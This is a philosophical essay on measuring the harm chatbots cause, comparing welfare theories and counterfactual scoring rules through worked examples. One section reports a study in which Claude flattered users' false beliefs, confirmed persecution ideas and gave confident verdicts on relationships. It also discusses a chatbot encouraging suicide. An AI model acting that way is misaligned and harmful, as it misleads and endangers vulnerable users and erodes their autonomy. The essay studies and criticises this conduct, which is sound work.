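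Something similar can happen even with the line at 0. Suppose D catches flu a year later and has a week at −1. Without the warning, D would have been dead by then, so on Harman's assumption about causation the warning caused that bad week too. Harman accepts this kind of result, saying that if you keep a couple late at dinner, and so change which child they conceive, you harm the child. She adds that this makes no practical difference, because nobody can foresee such effects when deciding what to do. But an evaluator who calculates a score afterwards knows about the flu and needs a reason to leave it out.

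The score also depends on the time unit. Six days at +4 and one at −3 average (6 × 4 − 3)/7 = +3, so the bad day shows up in daily scores but not in a weekly one.

Still, the line may be less of a problem than Richens and colleagues suggest. The formula counts how far each week falls below the line, so a week just under it adds almost nothing, and moving the line by half a point changes any week's score by at most half a point. Zero is also a better place for the line than other levels, since it is where a week stops being good for the person and starts being bad.

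Beckers and colleagues prefer a threshold that varies from case to case, which they call the default utility. For the lottery winner, it could be the value of the whole prize. People will disagree about where to set it, and Beckers and colleagues regard that as a strength because it shows what a dispute about harm is about. But they don't think a threshold is enough by itself. The best possible operation for an incurable disease may bring only temporary relief and leave the patient well below the level of a healthy life. It would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed the patient, so their definition of harm also requires an alternative in which the person does better.

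### Honest bad news

The rule gives the same score to the cruel reply and to the warning that saved D's life. Harman could defend this as she defends her view of surgery, by saying that the system harmed D and was right to do so. This defense has some merit, because two weeks of fear are bad for D. If a gentler warning would have got D to a doctor with only one week of fear, the score would fall from 8 to 4, as it should. A rule that gave D's warning a 0 because it turned out well would not distinguish a kind way of breaking the news from a brutal one.

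Rabenberg doubts that imperfect help always harms the person helped. In his example, your arm has been torn off and a wizard gives you a new one, which hurts when you raise it above your head. The wizard has put you in a new and somewhat bad state, so Harman's view implies that the wizard harmed you, which Rabenberg finds implausible. Harman can again reply that the harm was justified, but it is hard to believe that the wizard did any harm that needed justifying.

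The bigger difficulty for an evaluator is that the score doesn't show whether the harm was justified. Harman's surgeon is justified because the operation prevents a greater harm. To defend D's warning in the same way, the evaluator must also score the harm it prevented, which depends on what would have happened without it. Even then, the experiential formula gives the wrong answer. Without the warning, D would have had twenty good weeks and then died, with no bad weeks, so by this formula the warning caused 8 points of harm and prevented none. D gained eighty good weeks, but Harman denies that benefits can justify a harm merely by being larger than it. She can avoid the problem because her list of bad states includes death, which the formula leaves out. Training a model to minimise this score would teach it not to tell D about the symptom.

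### The comparison inside "causes"

Richens and colleagues argue that causal accounts still rely on an implicit comparison. To say that a reply caused a user's distress, you have to distinguish causes from coincidences, and the standard formal methods do this by considering what would have happened otherwise. Andreas and Günther give the simplest version in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, where one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. For example, Suzy's throwing a rock causes a window to shatter if the window would otherwise have stayed whole. By this test, saying that the cruel reply caused A's two bad weeks means that A would not have had them without it, which compares what happened to A with what would have happened without the reply.

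A defender of the rule can appeal to other theories of causation. Andreas and Günther themselves say that the simple test has direct counterexamples, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys alternatives that explain causation in terms of laws of nature, causal powers, or physical processes and mechanisms. An evaluator might trace a process from the reply to the distress, for instance by asking A what they were lying awake thinking about. That could work in a clear case, but it is much less likely to work if A's partner also left that week.

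A more convincing argument is that the hidden comparison is modest. To score A, the evaluator has to know whether A would have had two bad weeks without the cruel reply, but not how good those weeks would have been. The score is 8 whether they would have been at +1 or +6, while a comparative score would differ between the two cases.

This answer works for A, who was doing well before the reply, but it fails for people who were already in a bad state. Harman discusses a doctor who improves a patient's eyesight from very poor to moderately impaired, and an angry man in a bar who injures someone, worsening their eyesight from slightly to moderately impaired. She suggests that the doctor has not harmed anyone, because the patient was already visually impaired and the doctor did not cause that. But the man in the bar may not have caused his victim's earlier impairment either, and he obviously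 did harm them. She therefore adds the condition that one harms a person by causing them to be in a bad state "rather than in a better state". The man in the bar meets this condition and the doctor does not, so the comparison alone distinguishes the two cases.

Harman also uses comparison to judge how serious a harm is. She thinks deafening a child is worse than conceiving a child who will be deaf, because deafening also deprives the child of a life with hearing.

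The same problem arises in scoring chatbots. Suppose two depressed users each spend ten weeks at −4 while using one. Without it, the first would have been at −6 and the second at −2. If the evaluator attributes all those weeks to the chatbot, both users score 40, and if the evaluator attributes none of them to it because both users were already depressed, both score 0. A sensible score would be 0 for the first user, whom the chatbot helped, and 2 × 10 = 20 for the second, whom it made worse. To get those numbers, the evaluator has to estimate how each user would have been doing without the chatbot, which the state-based rule was meant to make unnecessary.

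## Deaths and other harms that nobody experiences

User B's painless death scores 0 under the state-based formula, although B loses a hundred weeks at +3, while the cruel reply to A scores 8. Most people would conclude that the formula is wrong. More than two thousand years ago, the Greek philosopher Epicurus defended a view much like the formula's result, that death does not harm the person who dies. The right way to fix the formula depends on where his argument goes wrong.

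### Epicurus's argument

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his reader that "death is nothing to us", because good and evil imply awareness and death removes all awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Pleasant experiences are the only things that are good for a person in themselves, and painful experiences are the only things that are bad in themselves.
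2. So nothing is bad for a person in itself unless it is an experience.
3. Being dead is not an experience.
4. So being dead is not bad for a person in itself.
5. Anything else that is bad for a person is bad because it makes them have something that is bad in itself.
6. Being dead does not make a person have any experiences, because by then the person no longer exists.
7. So being dead is not bad for a person because of its effects either.
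8. So being dead is not bad for the person who has died.

The argument is about being dead, not dying. Pain while dying would add to the state-based score like any other pain. Fear of death would add to it too, because the fear is unpleasant even if Epicurus was right that it is groundless. He thought that something that doesn't trouble us when it arrives shouldn't trouble us in advance.

The state-based formula incorporates steps 1 and 5, since it counts only experiences that are bad in themselves and that the system causes. B's score of 0 is therefore equivalent to Epicurus's conclusion. The most promising way to avoid that conclusion is to reject step 1 or step 5.

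Step 5 is the easier one to reject. The encyclopedia gives the example of an anaesthetic before surgery, which is good for the patient because it prevents suffering, whether or not it leads to pleasure. By the same reasoning, sedating someone just before a joyful occasion is bad for them, even if it causes no pain, because they miss the occasion. Something can therefore be bad for a person by keeping good things from them. A hedonist can accept this, so rejecting step 5 doesn't require giving up the view that only experiences matter.

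Rejecting step 1 is a bigger change. On a desire theory, for example, a parent who wants a distant child to be happy is better off if the child is happy, even if the parent never finds out. Explaining B's death doesn't require rejecting step 1, but explaining some of the other cases does.

### What death takes away

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that if death is bad, it is bad "only because of what it deprives us of". On this view, called the deprivation account, death harms the one who dies by taking away a good life. Nagel points out that we don't treat being dead as a condition that gets worse the longer it lasts. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not suffered more from death than Proust, even though he died three centuries earlier.

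The account can be written as a subtraction. Draper, who criticises it, quotes a formula from Fred Feldman's book *Confrontations with the Reaper*, on which the value of an event for a person is the value of the life they would lead if it happened, minus the value of the life they would lead if it didn't. Suppose B's life up to the day of the wrong answer was worth P. Then the value of the death for B is

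(P + 0) − (P + 100 × 3) = −300,

and B's harm score is 300. P cancels out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about B's past. Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, notes this consequence of the account: how bad a death is need have nothing to do with how good the life before it was.

One objection is that people often miss out on good things without being harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of us would have better lives if we were geniuses, yet it seems odd to say that our lack of genius harms us. Draper suggests that such cases are harmless because the missed goods were so unlikely. If that is right, the objection doesn't apply to B, who would very likely have had another hundred ordinary weeks. The objection does suggest that an evaluator should count the life a person would probably have had, not the longest possible one.

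An older objection comes from Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, who asked why anyone should mind not existing after death when nobody minds not having existed before birth. Nagel answers that a person could have died later than they did but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. He admits in a footnote that this doesn't fully satisfy him, and cites a suggestion by Robert Nozick. If people grew from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner, an early death would still seem worse than a late hatching. Lucretius's puzzle makes little difference to a harm score, because a chatbot can't change when a user was born.

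### When the dead are worse off

If the system made B worse off, when is B worse off? The simplest answer is during the hundred weeks that B would otherwise have enjoyed. Bradley (2009) defends this view in *Well-Being and Death*. He is also a hedonist, so he accepts step 1 of Epicurus's argument and still thinks death is bad. But B doesn't exist during those weeks. To say that B is doing worse than +3, one apparently has to give B some level of welfare, such as 0, and according to the encyclopedia, asking how well off a dead person is makes no more sense than asking how well off a bag of concrete is. Most theorists reject Bradley's answer for this kind of reason, according to a review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

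Other philosophers place the harm at the moment of death, because that is when the loss becomes certain. But an event can make someone worse off only later, as catching flu does once the person becomes ill. George Pitcher suggests that death can harm people before it happens, by making it true that some of what they want will never happen. On this view, someone who spends years on a book they will not live to finish is already worse off while writing it.

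One can also deny that the harm has a date. Nagel compares asking when the harm occurs to asking when Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV. Feldman holds that if one whole life is better than another, this is timelessly true, just as it is timelessly true that 6 is less than 7. This answer seems the most convincing, because the deprivation account compares lives, and such a comparison doesn't have to hold at a particular time.

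An evaluator can calculate B's score without settling this dispute. Bradley can subtract a hundred weeks at 0 from a hundred weeks at +3, Feldman can compare a life that contains those hundred weeks with one that doesn't, and both get 300. The dispute does matter for record-keeping, because an evaluator who enters a dead user as 0 each week will miss most of the harm if the follow-up is short. After ten weeks, the recorded loss from B's death would be 10 × 3 = 30 points, the same as for a living user left at 0 for ten weeks. If the living user then recovers, B's death is far more harmful, but a ten-week record gives both cases the same score.

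### A fixed penalty for death

Someone who wants to avoid these comparisons could keep counting bad states and add death to the list, with a penalty of K points. B and E then both score K, even though E would have died that evening anyway. Some people will welcome E's score, since the system's answer did kill E.

The rule doesn't set the size of K. Killing B is as bad as sending ten cruel replies like the one A received if K is 80, and as bad as sending a thousand if K is 8,000. An evaluator could ask people how much suffering they would accept to avoid dying, but their answers would presumably depend on how much good life they expected to have left, which K was supposed to let the evaluator ignore.

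A fixed penalty also gives every death the same score. Suppose one user dies at 20 and would otherwise have had sixty more years at +3 per week, while another dies at 95 and would have had two. The first loses 60 × 52 × 3 = 9,360 points of welfare and the second loses 2 × 52 × 3 = 312. No single penalty K is close to both numbers. Nagel compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. He says that Keats lost more, but that this doesn't make Tolstoy's loss insignificant.

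The best defence of a fixed penalty is that it treats people equally. Killing a 95-year-old is as much murder as killing a 20-year-old, and many people would dislike a score that counted the older person's death a thirtieth as much. But the law against murder is mainly about wrongs rather than the size of the harm. Two people can have an equal claim not to be killed even if one would lose far more, just as they have an equal claim not to be robbed when one is carrying more money.

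A less obvious problem is that saving a life only postpones a death. The system's warning saved D, who will still die one day, perhaps of a stroke at 80. On Harman's assumption about causation, the warning caused the stroke, just as it caused D's week of flu, so an evaluator who follows D for long enough will count K against the system because it saved D's life. The natural solution is to count only deaths that come sooner than they otherwise would have, but that again requires a comparison.

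Knox and colleagues include human death among the eleven kinds of harm that they consider fundamental, and cite Nagel's essay for it. If an evaluator scored every item on the list separately, death would carry a fixed penalty. But Nagel thinks death is bad only because it deprives people of other things, many of which are also on the list, such as emotional well-being, autonomy and relationships with other people. On his view, an evaluator who subtracted a fixed penalty for a death and then subtracted more for the friendships and happy years the person lost would count the same loss twice. Knox and colleagues don't commit themselves to this double counting, since they take no stance on which harms are bad in themselves and they define harm comparatively. Their list is better used as a reminder of what to look for than as a set of quantities to add up.

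### Losing a basic good

Matthew Hanser, whose account Rabenberg describes and criticises, instead treats suffering harm as an event. He thinks the central kind of harm is the loss of some quantity of a "basic good", such as sight or intelligence. Basic goods are roughly those that a person needs to get many of the other things that make for a reasonably happy life. A person who dies loses what Hanser calls the "vital" powers, so his account can count death as a harm without assigning the dead a welfare level, which he thinks they don't have.

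Rabenberg objects that nobody can literally lose their vital powers. He argues that if you can lose something, you can exist without it, and you can't exist without the powers that keep you alive. People do speak of losing their lives, but he regards this as a metaphor. The objection isn't obviously decisive, since Hanser could reply that death is the one loss a person doesn't survive.

For scoring, the bigger problem is that the account gives no measure of how large a loss is. The 20-year-old and the 95-year-old both lose all their vital powers. The strength of those powers doesn't seem enough to determine who loses more, because a frail 20-year-old with sixty years ahead still seems to lose more than a vigorous 95-year-old with two. That difference is hard to explain without mentioning the years.

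Hanser also counts "derivative" harms. Preventing someone from gaining a basic good is a level 2 harm, preventing someone from being protected against a loss is a level 3 harm, and so on without limit. Rabenberg calculates that someone who suffers a level 100 harm would suffer fifty harms at once, each depending on the one below. An evaluator who added up all fifty would get a meaningless total.

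| Death | Counting bad experiences | Fixed penalty | Loss of a basic good | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, who would have had 100 more weeks at +3 | 0 | K | A harm of unspecified size | 300 |
| E, who would have died that evening anyway | 0 | K | A harm of unspecified size | About 0 |
| A 20-year-old with 60 more years at +3 | 0 | K | A harm of unspecified size | 9,360 |
| A 95-year-old with 2 more years at +3 | 0 | K | A harm of unspecified size | 312 |

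Deprivation is the only one of these rules that both counts painless deaths and distinguishes between them. People will disagree about its score for E, but it has a more serious problem with users whose future looks bleak.

### Users in a suicidal crisis

Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide in a user who is in crisis, and the user dies. An evaluator who assumes the user would have kept feeling as they did that night might predict a hundred weeks at −2. The deprivation account then gives the death a harm score of −200, which makes it a benefit. A less pessimistic forecast of a hundred weeks at +0.1 gives a score of 10, a thirtieth of B's. A rule that treats this outcome as a minor failure, or even a success, is badly wrong.

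The result follows from a feature of the account that many people otherwise like, which is that it judges a death by the life the person would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would have flourished for 25 more years and then suffered for five, but it may be good for her overall if she would have fared badly for 25 years and done better only in the last five. The account can therefore explain why death is sometimes a release at the end of a terminal illness. But it is dangerous to apply this reasoning to someone whose future only seems hopeless.

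The most important reply is that the forecast is usually wrong. Hopelessness is a common symptom of depression, so a person in crisis tends to underestimate how good their life could be, and an evaluator who relies on that person's own outlook will repeat the mistake. Follow-up studies have consistently found that most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Suppose the crisis would have lasted ten weeks at −4, followed by forty years at +2, a little below B's ordinary level. The death then costs

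(40 × 52 × 2) − (10 × 4) = 4,160 − 40 = 4,120.

This reply keeps the deprivation account but can't guarantee that every such death will count as a grave harm, because the score now depends on evidence about how people's lives go after a crisis. Survival data provide only indirect evidence of this, since someone who doesn't die by suicide may still not live well, and people who survive may differ from those who don't. A few users may have a poor outlook, and the score for their deaths would still be low.

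Another reply is that being alive has value apart from how it feels. Nagel thinks that if you set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". An evaluator could represent this by adding a constant v to every conscious week. With v = 5, a hundred weeks at −2 become a hundred weeks at +3, so the user's death scores 300 even on the bleakest forecast, the same as B's did originally. B's score rises to 800. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between two conscious lives of the same length, because it adds the same amount to both.

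The drawback is that 0 no longer marks the point below which life is bad for the person living it. With v = 5, a week of agony at −4 becomes a good week, so the death of someone in permanent agony always counts as a harm. The encyclopedia argues that this is implausible because most people would rather be unconscious during surgery than feel it, which suggests that experience can be bad enough to be worse than none. Nagel himself says that enough particular evils can "perhaps" outweigh the value of experience. If they can, the constant raises the scores for such deaths but doesn't guarantee that they will always be high.

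An objective list theorist could say instead that the chatbot damaged the user's autonomy by pushing them toward an irreversible decision when they were least able to judge it. This explains why encouraging a person in crisis is worse than respecting a dying patient's settled refusal of treatment. But it gives up the idea that welfare depends only on how life feels. It also attributes much of the harm to how the person came to die, so it explains less of the harm to a user in the same condition who dies from a dosing mistake.

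On desire theories, the user's wish to die counts against treating death as a harm, but it is one desire among many. A parent in crisis may still want a daughter to get a good start in life, independently of their own survival, and death would prevent them from making sure she does. Death also prevents a person from forming and satisfying later desires. Whether death counts as a harm therefore depends on how much weight a theory gives to a present desire compared with the others. If the theory favours informed desires, there is good reason to distrust one formed in despair.

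The forecasting reply probably covers the great majority of real cases, and it requires the fewest changes. In the remaining cases, the chatbot's conduct is still wrong for reasons besides harm. Encouraging a vulnerable person to die is a grave wrong regardless of how good or bad their future is estimated to be, and a conduct score should treat it as one.

### Lives without awareness

The same bad advice can cause fatal errors and nearly fatal ones. Suppose B had fallen into a permanent coma instead of dying. Nagel thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking up. On the deprivation account, the coma scores 300 points over the hundred weeks, the same as death. On a list that includes death but not permanent unconsciousness, death would score K and the coma would score 0 until the patient died.

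In Nagel's next, harder case, an intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A carer satisfies his few remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the man himself, and that we can see this only by comparing him with the person he was and could still have been.

Comparing the man's two lives isn't enough to show that the injury harmed him if welfare is only a matter of feeling. If his contentment amounts to +3 a week and his old life would also have averaged +3, a hedonist who compares the two finds no loss. To count the injury as a harm, the evaluator has to value something besides pleasant experience, such as understanding or the ambitions he had before. Hanser's account can count it as a harm because intelligence is one of his basic goods. Calling the injury a harm therefore requires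 rejecting step 1 of Epicurus's argument as well as step 5, whereas calling B's death a harm requires rejecting only step 5.

Rabenberg describes a smaller harm of this kind, in which someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it before you wake. He thinks the break harms you and the restoration benefits you. A hedonist would say that nothing good or bad happened to you.

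### Harm after death

If people can be harmed by things they never experience, it may be possible to harm them after they die. Nagel thinks that breaking a promise made to someone on their deathbed injures the dead person. AI systems could conceivably cause this kind of harm. Knox and colleagues mention Eternime, a defunct startup that tried to build digital replicas of dead people that would "live forever". A replica might tell a dead user's children things that the user had carefully kept private.

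The obvious objection is that the replica can't change a life that is already over. Pitcher and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg answer with a version of the desire theory. While alive, the user wanted the secret kept for good. The replica's disclosure makes it true that this desire would be thwarted, and so makes the user's life worse without causing anything in the past. On Pitcher's view, the user was worse off for as long as they had the desire.

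Ernest Partridge accepts that people can wrong the dead but denies that they can harm them. He thinks that thwarting a person's desire harms them only if they still have the desire at the time. Derek Parfit replied that this holds for some desires but not for others. You may want to swim this afternoon only if you still feel like it then, but parents usually want their children to flourish even after they themselves have died.

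Pitcher's view would be awkward for an evaluator because no user's record would ever be complete. A life scored as good when it ended could turn out years later to have been worse than anyone thought. Hedonists avoid this problem because nothing that happens after a person's death can change how their life felt.

### Losses that living users never notice

Nagel argues that living people can also be harmed by things they never experience. He rejects the view that what you don't know can't hurt you, because it implies that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed was already bad.

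A hedonist can reply that betrayals usually lead to suffering, so people learn to hate all of them, even the rare ones that have no effect. This explains the reaction, but many people would still choose a life with loyal friends over a life that felt exactly the same but had false ones. A lonely user who believes that an AI companion loves them may be in the same position as someone with false friends.

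The table below shows how the three kinds of theory treat these cases when the evaluator compares the user's life with how it would otherwise have gone.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless death or permanent coma | A harm, if the lost weeks would have been pleasant overall | A harm, if it thwarts or prevents enough desires | A harm, through the loss of goods such as friendship and knowledge |
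| Reduction to a contented infant | A harm only if the new life is less pleasant | A harm, if earlier desires still count | A harm, if understanding is on the list |
| Disclosure of a secret after death | No harm | A harm, if the person wanted it kept for good | A harm only if the list includes something like privacy or reputation |
| Betrayal that the victim never discovers | No harm, unless it makes life less pleasant in some other way | A harm, if the victim wanted loyal friends | A harm, if real friendship is on the list |
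| False belief that the user never corrects | No harm, unless acting on it makes life less pleasant | A harm, if the user wanted the truth | A harm, if knowledge is on the list |
| Loss of independent judgement | No harm, unless it leads to a less pleasant life | A harm, if the user wanted to decide for themselves | A harm, if autonomy is on the list |

The cases in the last two rows are the most relevant to chatbots, because people increasingly ask them what to believe and what to do. Knox and colleagues list deception as a fundamental harm, which they define as being led into a false belief by someone's "willful misrepresentation". A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake without deliberately misrepresenting anything would not be deceiving the user under this definition, even though the user ends up believing the same falsehood.

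### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for losses of this kind in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. People can be in any of these states without feeling bad, so the definition covers harms that a questionnaire about mood would miss.

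Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly lenient test because the scale has only four levels. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

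Claude misled people more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by making things up, which it rarely did. Some users described ordinary events as evidence that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict. Others asked for the exact wording of a message to someone they were dating and sent it unchanged. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

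The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, which makes the study more informative than one that rates only the chatbot's replies. Of the 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048%) showed signs of distorted beliefs and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions. Some users who adopted a conspiracy theory went on to lose money, end relationships or become isolated. Every theory of welfare can count the suffering this caused. But most of these users showed no regret and kept their beliefs, and only some theories count the false belief as a further harm. Users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot were more likely to notice that something was wrong, saying things like "it wasn't me".

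The study found no cases in which a user's value judgments had clearly become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the method could detect it only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who had gradually adopted the chatbot's values in place of their own would have little reason to do that.

Users' ratings can also miss harms that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues examined over half a million conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.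 Part of this contrast comes from the method, since expressions of regret were among the signs of distorted actions and judgments, and people who regret something are unlikely to rate it highly. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a harm score based on satisfaction would count many of the misled users as well served.

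This matters for training because developers use human preferences to teach models which replies are better. The researchers tested one model trained to predict such preferences, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering ones were, so on these prompts the preference model did not push Claude toward disempowering users but did little to prevent it.

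The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out a loss of autonomy that some theorists would count as a harm. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, and compare it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about every decision, from what to say to their sister to which job to take, and always receives advice that fits their values. Their beliefs are accurate and their actions are ones they would endorse, so they are not disempowered in the study's sense. But they no longer govern their own life, and Knox and colleagues list this kind of reduced autonomy as a harm. A desire theorist would ask whether the person minds, and a hedonist would ask only whether the decisions turn out well.

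Sharma and colleagues say that for users in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment, because encouraging independence could delay the help they need. On the deprivation account, this priority is easy to justify, since someone who loses a little independence for an evening may gain decades of life.

Even for beliefs, the study can't show how much harm Claude did. An interaction counts as disempowering to the extent that it moves a user away from accurate beliefs, authentic judgments or fitting actions, but many of the users with elaborate theories already held them before the conversation. Some might have dropped the idea if the chatbot had questioned it. Others might have found people who agreed with them on a forum the same evening and ended up just as convinced. The transcripts of the two groups could look identical, even though the chatbot affected what the first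 group ended up believing and made no lasting difference to the second.

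## Scoring harm by comparison with what would have happened

To tell those two groups apart, an evaluator has to work out what each user would have believed without the chatbot. The counterfactual comparative account defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls it the dominant theory and names Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent.

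Feinberg came to the subject through criminal law. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets the state prohibit conduct only to prevent harm to others, so applying it requires knowing what harm is. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, Feinberg (1986) tests his definition on lawsuits about children born with severe impairments. One girl lived for only four years, and her parents would not have conceived her if a testing laboratory had done its work properly. Feinberg argues that she did not lose the 72.6 years between her lifespan and the average, because her only alternative was never to have existed. His comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, which may be nothing like a normal life.

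What would have happened without the advice may also be very different from the user's past. Suppose user C was at +3 a week before receiving a windfall, then lost half of it by following bad advice. C is still at +5, so comparing C's life now with C's life before the windfall would show no harm from the advice.

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem defends the account against five objections, partly by arguing that statements about what would have happened depend on context. For example, "without that reply" could mean with no reply or with a kinder one, and the choice between them can change the score. The table of cases already specifies the alternative for the five users.

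### The five users' comparative scores

The score is a subtraction:

comparative score = total welfare without the system's action − total welfare with it.

A positive number is a harm and a negative one is a benefit.

| User | Total with the system's action | Total without it | Comparative result | State-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cruel reply) | 2 × (−4) + 98 × 3 = 286 | 300 | Harm of 14 | 8 |
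| B (fatal advice) | 0 | 300 | Harm of 300 | 0 |
| C (lost half of a windfall) | 500 | 600 | Harm of 100 | 0 |
| D (warning about a symptom) | 286 | 20 × 3 = 60 | Benefit of 226 | 8 |
| E (fatal advice, would have died anyway) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and D live through identical weeks, and both total 286. Their scores differ because A would otherwise have had 300 and D only 60. A's harm is 14 rather than 8 because the cruel reply also deprived A of the two ordinary weeks that the bad ones replaced. The rule also distinguishes between the two depressed users who spent ten weeks at −4. The one who would have been at −6 gets a benefit of 20, and the one who would have been at −2 gets a harm of 20.

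D's net benefit of 226 doesn't show the two weeks of fear, but an evaluator can show them by making the comparison week by week and reporting the loss and the gain separately. In the first two weeks, D is 7 points a week worse off than without the warning, a loss of 14, the same as A's. In the last eighty weeks, D gains 3 points a week, or 240. The net benefit is 240 − 14 = 226.

C's score is seven times A's, though many people would expect A's to be higher. A lost point of welfare counts the same however well or badly off the person is, so a small loss that lasts two years outweighs a large one that lasts a fortnight. An evaluator who thinks losses matter more when people are already suffering can give those losses more weight, but it is clearer to do so after measuring them.

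The philosopher Neil Feit gives a more general reason not to infer a harm's moral importance from its size. According to the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, his book *Bad Things* defends the counterfactual comparative account but argues that our reasons against harming others are fairly weak in themselves, and become strong only when the other person has a legitimate interest in how we behave. Critics think this concedes too much, since people ordinarily treat harm as morally weighty, and *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defence fails. The dispute matters less for scoring, because harm is one of several measurements and conduct scores can record the wrongs.

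User E's score is harder to accept and remains an open problem for the account. The same wrong answer killed B and E, yet E's score is 0 because E would have died that evening anyway from following a website. Developers already reason this way in some cases. Guidance for Claude in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists "counterfactual impact" among the factors in weighing a possible harm, and gives requests for freely available information as an example. Considering counterfactual impact seems sensible when deciding whether to answer a question, but it is much odder to say that an answer did no harm to a user it killed.

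### Harm and benefit as expected values

Nobody can know what would have happened to a real user otherwise, so Richens and colleagues use probabilities calculated from a structural causal model. Such a model contains observable variables, such as the action and the outcome, and unobserved background factors, such as a patient's genes. Its equations are deterministic, so the action and the background factors together determine the outcome.

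To find out what would have happened to a particular person, one works out which background factors fit what did happen, holds them fixed, changes the action and solves the equations again. The replacement is the default action, which the evaluator has to choose and which could be a placebo, standard care or doing nothing. If U is the person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for them), then

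harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U in fact)

benefit = average of max(0, U in fact − U under the default).

The averages run over the outcomes that the default action might have had for this person, given everything that did happen. Because of the "max", a possibility in which the person would have done worse under the default action adds 0 to the harm instead of reducing it. Estimating an action's harm in advance requires a second average, over the outcomes that action might have.

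Their first theorem connects these quantities to ordinary decision theory:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

For any one person, the benefit minus the harm equals the difference between the two utilities, because one of the two "max" terms is always 0. Averaging over everyone proves the theorem. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm that is matched by an equal extra benefit. For example, if one action causes 50 more units of harm and 50 more units of benefit than another, the agent has no reason to prefer either.

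### Two treatments with the same death rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a disease that kills half of the people who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The model has three background factors, which are independent of each other:

- Half of the patients are robust and would recover without treatment.
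- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2 and die if they take it.

Taking no treatment as the default and counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the results are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | Resistant and not robust: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Allergic: 20% |
| Expected harm (die, but would have lived untreated) | 0% | Allergic and robust: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
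| Expected benefit (live, but would have died untreated) | Not resistant and not robust: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Not allergic and not robust: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

Treatment 1 can't harm anyone, because the only patients who die after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 saves more people from the disease but kills some who would have survived without treatment. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires, so comparing death rates shows no difference between them.

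The definition also gives a score for a patient whose outcome is known. If someone took treatment 2 and died, they must have been allergic, but there is a 50% chance that they were also robust. The harm to that patient is therefore 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the overall harm is again 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

The 10% figure depends on allergy and robustness being unrelated. Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if every allergic patient were robust, and nobody if none were. The death rate would be 20% in all three cases, which makes it difficult to estimate harm from a trial that records only who lived and who died.

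### A penalty for harm

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues give it one by subtracting a penalty:

harm-penalised utility = U − λ × harm.

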